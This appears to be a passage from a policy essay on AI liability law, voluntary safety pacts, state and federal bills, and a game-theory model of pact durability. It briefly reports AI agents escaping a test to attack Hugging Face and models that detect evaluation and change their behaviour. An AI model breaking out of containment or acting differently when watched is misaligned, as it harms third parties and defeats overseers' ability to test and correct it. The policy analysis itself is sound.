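Bonta also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The 2023 White House commitments are similar evidence. OpenAI agreed then that companies should study what models do when they can use tools, so it would struggle to claim it had not considered the question. On 12 November, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company to freeze the development of AI that could escape human control. Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, reports that the plaintiffs rely partly on the companies' own executives' predictions of catastrophe.

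A company might decide to stop warning people, which would be bad for safety and wouldn't be much of a legal defence, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company should have known as well as what this one did know. After July, every frontier developer should know that agents can break out of a test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", so the company would find it very hard to describe a second one as a surprise.

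### When a stranger modifies an open-weight model

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with hacking. A stranger downloads it, removes the refusals in an afternoon, and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, harming patients.

The stranger who misused the model is liable but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so the patients' lawyers will consider suing the developer. To win a negligence case, they would have to show that the developer should have foreseen this kind of misuse. A third person's crime doesn't excuse a defendant who should have expected it. Developers who signed the Paris Declaration have acknowledged in writing the risk that people will remove safeguards, and a plaintiff could quote that acknowledgement against them.

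The lawyers would also have to show that the release was careless. A developer could answer with evidence that it had tested the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and found little danger.

The patients would then have to show that the release made a difference. Here the developer could use the argument about marginal risk as a legal defence. If the stranger would otherwise have used an equally good model, the patients would have been hurt anyway, so the release didn't cause their injuries. This defence is strong for an ordinary open model but weak for the first one with a dangerous new ability.

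A product liability claim is also difficult, because a manufacturer generally answers for defects that were there when the product left its hands, and this stranger changed the product afterwards. American courts often hold manufacturers responsible for changes they should have expected, but a free download may not count as a sale. The EU's directive is clearer. It makes anyone who substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer, and it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university would clearly benefit from that exclusion, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service might not.

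The licence won't protect the developer much from the patients' claims. Licences such as Apache 2.0 disclaim liability only towards people who accept them, and the patients never did.

A closed laboratory can see what its users do, which avoids some of these problems but creates others. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Nobody could bring that claim against an open-weight developer over a private copy of its model, because the developer never saw what happened on it. If courts are strict with companies that monitor their users and lenient with those that can't, developers will have a reason to give up control.

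### SB 1047 and the dispute over upstream liability

Open-weight advocates call the original developer's responsibility for what later users do "upstream liability", and they fought hardest over it in California in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have qualified as a critical harm.

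The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Open-source groups objected that this was impossible for downloaded copies. Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement covered only models under the developer's control, much like the later shutdown clause in Paris.

The provision on derivative models, meaning copies and modified versions, was harder to fix. Under the final text, the original developer remained responsible for a modified version unless someone else spent at least $10 million and a very large amount of computing power retraining it, in which case that person became the developer. This threshold would have protected a laboratory if another big company rebuilt its model. But the stranger in the hospital example might spend a few hundred dollars, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent the attack if the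 harm was large enough.

Meta opposed the bill and argued that it would discourage open releases by making developers answer for things they couldn't control. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the open research group EleutherAI raised similar concerns in a joint letter. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An open-weight developer can't watch or stop the people who use its model.
2. It earns nothing from most of them, so it can't charge them for the risk.
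3. A developer that must pay for harm it can neither prevent nor charge for will stop releasing weights.

The first two premises are mostly true, but the third depends on the kind of liability. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, its developer faces an expected cost of $1 million a year under strict liability. An insurer might refuse to cover a risk with so little data behind it. A closed laboratory could add the cost to its subscriptions, but a developer that gives its model away couldn't. Strict liability for everything users do might well end many open releases.

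SB 1047 required only reasonable care, and only from developers of the most expensive models. A developer that tested its model properly and found no serious danger would have met that duty even if the tests later proved wrong. Open-source advocates' best reply is that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such a model, and a developer might have to pay lawyers for years to find out. That cost is real, but it is a better argument for clear testing standards than for an exemption.

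Critics of open weights say that an exemption would leave victims without a remedy. They are right about cases like the hospital's, where the person who did the damage can't pay. An exemption would also weaken a developer's reason to test before releasing weights it can never take back. But negligence law doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because victims get nothing from a developer that was careful. An insurance pool would do more to compensate them. American nuclear plants have had one since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act, which makes operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, and caps their total liability. None of the AI pacts includes such a fund.

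Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objections were that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The veto left open who should be liable for harm caused by a modified model.

### How a safe harbour disappeared from SB 813

California's next attempt began with protection for developers. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed that private organisations approved by the attorney general could certify AI models as safe. The legal value of a certificate shrank as the bill moved through the legislature:

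| Version | What a certificate or audit does in a lawsuit over harm |
| --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Gives the developer a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Makes the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

Supporters of the first version hoped the reward would encourage developers to join voluntarily and address risks early. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that this would be more predictable for developers than leaving the rules to lawsuits. It's a decent argument, since a safe harbour gives even a selfish company a reason to accept outside checks.

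The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff disagreed, pointing out that companies with immunity have less reason to be careful and that injured people bear losses they didn't cause. The defence would have applied to any model with a certificate at the time of the injury, so a certifier's mistake could have left the victim with nothing. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, also hoped to become a certifier. The committee didn't accuse Fathom of bad faith, but a certifier that sells legal protection has a reason to keep its customers happy. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California both opposed this version, although businesses and the lawyers who sue them rarely agree about liability.

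The May 2025 version, described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), was a smaller concession than it sounds. Victims who sue for negligence already have to prove that the developer was careless, so the presumption would mostly have given juries another reason to side with the developer.

The signed law contains neither protection. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law doesn't require any developer to have an audit, and it doesn't make anyone liable solely for missing a standard. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* acknowledges that the phrase's exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That is possible, but the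 wording doesn't favour either side. A clean audit would help the developer, while one that listed weaknesses the developer never fixed would help the victim.

Support for the bill also changed. By July 2026, a range of AI safety groups backed it and several technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Once the legal reward was gone, the bill mainly aimed to make audits more rigorous, so industry had less to gain.

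### Federal proposals and the sentence in Paris

Two bills that senators introduced in 2025 take nearly opposite approaches. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI on a client's behalf. In return, developers would have to publish and update technical documentation, including the model's known limits. Developers who acted recklessly would lose this protection. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool properly, which makes sense when a trained doctor can check the AI's answer. The bill wouldn't protect OpenAI if Hugging Face sued, since Hugging Face wasn't anyone's client, or the developer in the hospital example.

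The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Someone who substantially modified a system could become liable in the developer's place. For open weights, much would depend on whether removing a model's refusals counts as a substantial modification. If it does, victims could sue only the person who modified the model, whom they may never find. Otherwise, developers would face liability for harm caused by other people's modified versions of their models, which they opposed in SB 1047.

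The Paris Declaration contains one sentence on liability, in which governments "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for "large-scale damages", including damage across borders, according to the text on Government.nl. The sentence gives two reasons, protecting the people affected and giving AI companies legal certainty. These aims can conflict. A rule that developers always pay would protect victims well, while a cap on what developers owe would give companies more certainty, and a government could cite the sentence to support either. The Declaration also mentions "clear incentives" to encourage safety, which could include a safe harbour. Its principle that responsibility depends on each party's role doesn't settle how the developer, a stranger who uses the model and the site that hosts it should divide the cost.

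### What laboratories say and what they lobby for

Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is fairly consistent with its later refusal to sign the EU Code. It seems to accept safety promises more readily when a regulator or a court can't use them against it. Its open releases also give it a real reason to object to upstream liability, so self-interest doesn't fully explain its position.

OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with its lobbying. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required no licence, and said that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. It is reasonable for a company to want one set of rules instead of fifty, but preferring a federal law that doesn't exist over a state bill that might pass commits it to nothing. OpenAI's support for a particular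 federal bill that made it liable for harm would be stronger evidence of its view.

Anthropic asked for major changes to SB 1047 in July 2024. It wanted the bill to drop enforcement of safety rules before harm occurred and rely more on holding companies liable for actual catastrophes. Wiener accepted several of its suggestions, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic never formally endorsed it. By June 2026, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, Amodei was asking for mandatory tests and a power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. Anthropic had said in 2024 that testing would probably become a legal requirement once people knew how to do it well, so he can reasonably describe this as the next step rather than a reversal. The proposal also suits Anthropic commercially, because an open-weight competitor couldn't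 fully obey an order to reverse a release.

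## Whether a voluntary pact delays law or prepares it

Amodei and Zuckerberg both signed the White House Accord but want opposite things from Congress, so if the Accord helps one of them, it probably hurts the other.

A pact could affect legislation in two opposite ways. In displacement, the pact removes the pressure to legislate, so lawmakers delay, weaken or drop a law they would otherwise have passed. In codification, lawmakers turn the pact's terms into legal duties, which also bind companies that never signed. One pact could do both, for instance by helping a law on audits pass and preventing one on licences.

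It is hard to prove that a pact kept a law from passing, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pact. Good evidence would be a bill that was moving before the signing and stopped afterwards, or legislators who gave the pact as their reason for voting no. For a law to have codified a pact's promise, the promise has to come before the statute and the two should have similar terms. Similar terms alone aren't enough, since both could copy an older source.

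### The bill that failed on the day of the signing

On 29 September 2026, the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill through the Senate that would mandate reviews of advanced AI. Two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, co-sponsored the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

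The bill would almost certainly have failed even without the Accord, though the timing suggests a link. Three Democrats were asking every Republican to let a contested bill through five weeks before an election.

Other bills had stalled before the signing. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill that would require a "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, saying Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions (News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The same day, Everett and Gold described the chance of a law before the midterms as essentially gone (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

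Cruz was working on a bill of his own with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. On the morning of the signing, a few hours before the executives met Trump, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that committee work would have to wait until after the election.

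Warner didn't fully support Cruz's bill either. In a Reuters interview, published by The Straits Times as *'I'm not a doomer'*, he said much of the bill concerned reporting incidents after they happened. The Senate failed to act partly because senators who wanted a law disagreed about what it should do.

The Accord's origins are somewhat more suspicious. Zuckerberg may well have hoped to head off a law, given his dinner conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson. But Johnson had already said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), so there was little legislation left to head off that autumn.

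The pressure to legislate has grown since then, and the Accord hasn't calmed voters. In November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*).

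The pact is more likely to displace a law in 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats will need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. A reluctant Republican could argue that the largest developers have already hired auditors and set up board committees, so a law requiring these steps is unnecessary. That argument would be much stronger if the companies met their December and January deadlines, so a pact that works fairly well may be more likely to displace a law than one that everyone ignores.

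### Whether weak rules are worse than none

Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argue that weak rules can be worse than none. One version of the argument is that politicians mostly act when the public is alarmed. A weak rule may calm people as well as a strong one would, so the government loses its chance to pass a stronger one while the danger remains.

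The first part is plausible, since the attack on Hugging Face prompted several of the bills. The second part doesn't fit the Accord very well, because experts mocked it and voters stayed worried.

I find another version, about legal power, more convincing. A weak federal statute can cancel stronger state laws, which a voluntary pact can't do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required safety frameworks and outside audits, but it would also have stopped states from regulating AI models for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If that group was right, a state preparing a stricter law would have been better off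 without the draft.

But later laws can also build on a weak rule. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed a much milder bill, SB 53, the following year, and other states have since passed frontier AI bills of their own.

### From promises to statutes

Signatories would find it awkward to call mandatory audits unreasonable, because the Accord mentions codifying its steps "over time", though it doesn't call for a law.

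More than three years after the 2023 White House commitments, no federal statute has replaced them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. An executive order can quickly make a voluntary commitment mandatory, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, and Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025.

States have made more lasting progress. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had promised to do, and to follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which aims to make developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's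 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

SB 53 is good evidence that a voluntary pact can prepare the way for law, because developers pledged to publish safety frameworks before the law required much the same document. The pledge probably also made the law easier to pass, since a developer that had already published a framework could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. But like the pledge, the law doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so a company can still comply with vague thresholds.

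For other practices, legislators had the idea first:

| Practice | Voluntary promise | Bill or law | Which came first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | The promise |
| Let the government test models before release | Bletchley pledge, November 2023 | Warner's Secure AI Development Act, July 2026, not passed | The promise |
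| Undergo outside audits | White House Accord, September 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026, not passed | The bill |
| Be able to shut a model down | Paris Declaration, November 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026, not passed | The bill |

SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required both outside audits and a shutdown capability. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, it would be more accurate to say that the Accord borrowed from bills than that the law codified the Accord, though its signatories will be able to make the second claim. A company might borrow an idea because it agrees with it, or because it hopes a mild voluntary version will make the law look unnecessary.

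The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, shows how much a law could add to the Accord's four layers. WLRN explains that a new Commerce Department official would license the organisations that assess developers. If the department issued licences carefully, a developer couldn't satisfy the law by hiring a sympathetic consultant for two days.

### The federal testing scheme

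The US government's scheme for testing new models shows a third possibility, in which a voluntary arrangement starts to feel compulsory without any new law.

It began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. In May, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks got the first planned order put on hold. Semafor's sources said they succeeded by appealing to officials who want AI to advance quickly, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

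Trump signed an order anyway on 2 June. It told officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release, and said that nothing in that part authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order disrupted work on legislation. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* called it "another wrench in the works", and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked for a few days to "put everything together again". This is better evidence of displacement than anything that happened on the day of the Accord. But the disruption was short, as Obernolte and Trahan published their draft two days after the order.

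On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

Officials finished the framework by early August and presented it to leading developers, but decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from other reports and people familiar with it. A developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national-security risks, but a person familiar with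 the briefing said neither term was clearly defined.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It says the administration's steps amount to a licensing system only when taken together. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the scheme "de facto licensing".

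Trahan objected mainly to secrecy and control by the national security agencies. She said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators also pressed the administration about its opaque standards, according to Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid the review, but smaller and open-source laboratories worried that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some developers didn't know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. The exclusion would also apply to the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

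The administration's best defence is that the text of its order rules out licensing. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request and launch GPT-5.6 to everyone. Export controls also rest on a separate law, and the Center for American Progress concedes that using them against Mythos may have been legitimate.

That defence is correct about the law, but OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market, which changes what a request means. Two cases in one month aren't enough to prove that every developer now needs permission, and the framework's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check. I think the secrecy is the worse problem, because even a strict licensing law normally tells companies what they must do to get a licence and lets them appeal a refusal.

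Two bills from July would replace parts of this arrangement with law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that this would be the only way federal officials could restrict frontier models on those grounds, and that violations could carry penalties of up to $10 million each per day. The bill would limit the president as well as the companies, though officials might still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

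Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make testing before deployment mandatory and require developers to show the government their models. But the government apparently couldn't block a release, because the director of the National Security Agency would only share guidance that developers could choose whether to follow. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this arrangement as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing.

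The voluntary scheme therefore seems to have encouraged legislation in the end, partly because it worked badly. Companies also have a reason to want a statute once the alternative is informal pressure from the White House.

### Whether companies that favour law favour the same law

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, and Amodei wants Congress to require testing and limit the speed of AI development. Both favour regulation, but a law that suits one company may not suit another. A major dispute is over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

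Pre-emption can work as a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 10 days:

| Existing state rule | If the federal law is a ceiling | If the federal law is a floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report within 3 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| Report within 15 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| No rule | 10 days | 10 days |

A federal ceiling gives companies one deadline nationwide. Under a federal floor, a company that operates nationally still has to meet the strictest state's deadline, but no state falls below the federal standard.

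Congress has so far refused to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Trump then tried to discourage them by executive order. His December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

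The White House also intervened in Utah against HB 286, a bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Seven months later, Trump hosted the Accord and praised companies for policing themselves. His administration evidently accepts safety measures more readily when they are voluntary promises than when they are state laws.

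At least one signatory has behaved similarly. Before it signed the Accord, xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, as did the Justice Department. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Given its lawsuit, xAI's signature is poor evidence that it would welcome binding rules, although a company can sensibly accept the Accord and dislike Colorado's law because they cover different things.

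The FRONTIER Act was at first fairly close to a ceiling on state regulation. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The word "new" might have spared laws like SB 53, but Utah probably could not have passed HB 286. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the clause a floor, which states could exceed, and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

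The technology industry mostly wants uniform rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", and argued that inconsistent state laws cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is fair for AI laws in general, since a small company can't easily follow fifty sets of rules, but it is a weak objection to laws on frontier models. HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, which few small businesses could afford.

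CCIA's economist estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster use of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on his own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws as a whole, so it is little help in judging what it would cost to let California keep its rules for a handful of frontier developers.

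Fiefia proposed a different split to the same panel, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states keeping authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. That would give companies something close to a single standard, but a strict one.

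OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but by May 2026 it was promoting state rules, reportedly with the White House's permission (Semafor). This is consistent with its preference for federal rules if it sees state laws as a stopgap or a model for a federal law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that year, although he also wanted a federal transparency standard.

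How companies respond to Trahan's floor is a good test of what they want from a federal law. A company that mainly wants its competitors to take the same precautions should be able to accept the floor, since every frontier developer would have to meet it. The floor would offer almost nothing to companies that mainly want to escape state laws, so they should prefer to keep the Accord.

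## What makes a pact last

A company that prefers the Accord to a law may still change its mind when a promised safeguard delays its best product. The pact's durability then matters, meaning how long it keeps constraining what its signatories do. Its text can stay on a government website for years after the companies have stopped following it.

### The choice to keep or break a pact

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide, has a simple way to think about durability. Suppose a few AI companies have promised to let outsiders test every new model before release. Each quarter, each company chooses whether to keep the promise, and its income depends on what it and the others do:

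- It earns R per quarter while every company keeps the pact.
- It earns T per quarter while it secretly skips the tests and the others still do them. T is higher than R because tests cost money and delay sales.
- It earns P per quarter once the others have found out and the pact has collapsed. P is lower than R because every company then has to rush, and accidents scare off customers.

The breach stays secret for k quarters. A dollar next quarter is worth d dollars to the company now, where d is between 0 and 1.

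A company that always keeps the pact has an income worth R + Rd + Rd² + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A company that breaks it earns T for k quarters and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the pact therefore pays if R is at least T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k, which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a company gains each quarter by cheating, and the bottom is what it loses each quarter once the others catch it. The d^k on the left is how much the company cares today about the income it will earn after being caught.

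If T = 14, R = 10 and P = 6, the fraction is 4/8, or 0.50. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the others notice a breach after one quarter, a company keeps the pact as long as its d is at least 0.50. If they need two quarters, d has to be at least 0.71, because 0.71 squared is about 0.50.

For a company with a d of 0.6, which falls between the two thresholds, keeping the pact is worth 25. Breaking it is worth 23 if the others notice after one quarter and 27.8 if they notice after two. The same company would therefore keep the pact under quarterly audits and break it under half-yearly ones.

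### When outsiders weaken a pact

People often object that a pact is pointless unless everyone joins. The table shows when that's true, using the same starting numbers.

| What changes | T | R | P | Smallest d if k = 1 | Smallest d if k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 14 | 10 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| An outside developer takes 2 from companies that keep the pact | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
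| An outside developer takes 2 from everyone | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| A penalty takes 2 from companies that break the pact | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

In the second row, an outside developer releases its models without waiting for tests and wins customers who don't want to wait. A company that secretly skips the tests is just as fast, so it loses nothing. Honest companies bear the whole loss, which makes the pact much harder to sustain. If the outsider pushed R down to 6, no amount of patience would sustain the pact.

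In the third row, the outsider sells something so cheaply that every company has to cut its prices, whether or not it keeps the pact. The signatories earn less but are no more tempted to break the pact. An outsider weakens a pact only if it reduces a company's total future profits more when the company keeps the pact than when it breaks it.

Penalties can make up for some of this. If an outsider has cut R to 8, a penalty that lowers T from 14 to 10 brings the required d back to 0.50.

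### What the model leaves out

The model treats the companies as equals, but a company that is behind may gain more from cheating than the leader does. It also assumes that companies always notice a breach by another after exactly k quarters and never accuse an innocent company. In practice, two companies could easily disagree about whether a test was good enough.

It also assumes that the income figures stay the same. Some people in AI expect one company to gain a decisive lead soon, after which there would be no pact to return to. If a company sees a 40% chance of that every quarter, its d can't be higher than 0.6, however patient it is. A pact is therefore most fragile among companies that think the race is nearly over. Those companies may also be the most afraid of an accident, which would make cheating less attractive, and it's hard to say which effect is stronger.

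Even when keeping the pact can serve a company's interests, it does so only if the company expects the others to keep it too. If all the companies expect each other to cheat, they will all cheat, and their expectations will prove correct.

The model also relies on an odd punishment. Companies keep to the pact because if one cheats, the others will stop taking precautions too. That would put the public at greater risk, whereas the collapse of a price-fixing cartel gives its customers lower prices. Fines, lost contracts and lost staff are better punishments because they fall on the company that cheated.

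### The temptation and the delay today

OpenAI has disclosed some of the time and computing power that its safeguards take. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A competitor that secretly skipped the monitoring could spend that computing power on research. The figure is OpenAI's own and varies a lot between tasks, but it suggests that a developer could gain much more by secretly breaking a pact while others keep it than by keeping it too.

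For many promises, a breach would probably go unnoticed for more than three months. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and since July a report may leave out the 30 days before publication. A problem that arose just after the cut-off could therefore stay out of public view for about seven months. Anthropic also pays for an outside review of whether it follows its own procedures, but only about once a year.

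Embedded evaluators should shorten the delay. In November OpenAI let in four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists rules for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and disclosure periods before publication. The model depends on what competitors know, and because of the disclosure periods they may hear about a problem well after the evaluators do.

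More capable models could make breaches of a pact harder to find. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Even monthly evaluations could therefore miss a breach.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised more than the model predicts any company would. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't meet those requirements. The commitment did not depend on what its competitors did.

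Version 3.0 dropped that promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

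Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in its announcement. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but that didn't show they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials ended after better models had come out. The US government had also shown little interest in safety rules. And some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

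The model supports Anthropic's main argument. A company earns R when everyone keeps the pact. If it kept the pact alone, it would earn less than P, perhaps 3 in the example, and no company will accept 3 forever if it can get 6. An unconditional promise also gives competitors no reason to be careful, because they can keep earning T without any response.

But Anthropic gave up the promise because of a forecast, and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A fair defence is that a company that rewrites its policy in the middle of a crisis looks worse, and may make worse decisions, than one that does so early. The drawback is that everyone learned Anthropic could drop the promise before it had been tested.

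Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The word "all" makes the second situation rare, because a single careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. If Anthropic has five close competitors and an independent 80% chance of establishing that each one is careful, it will succeed for all five only about a third of the time.

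Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI lab's promises worthless. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, writes that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be open to revision.

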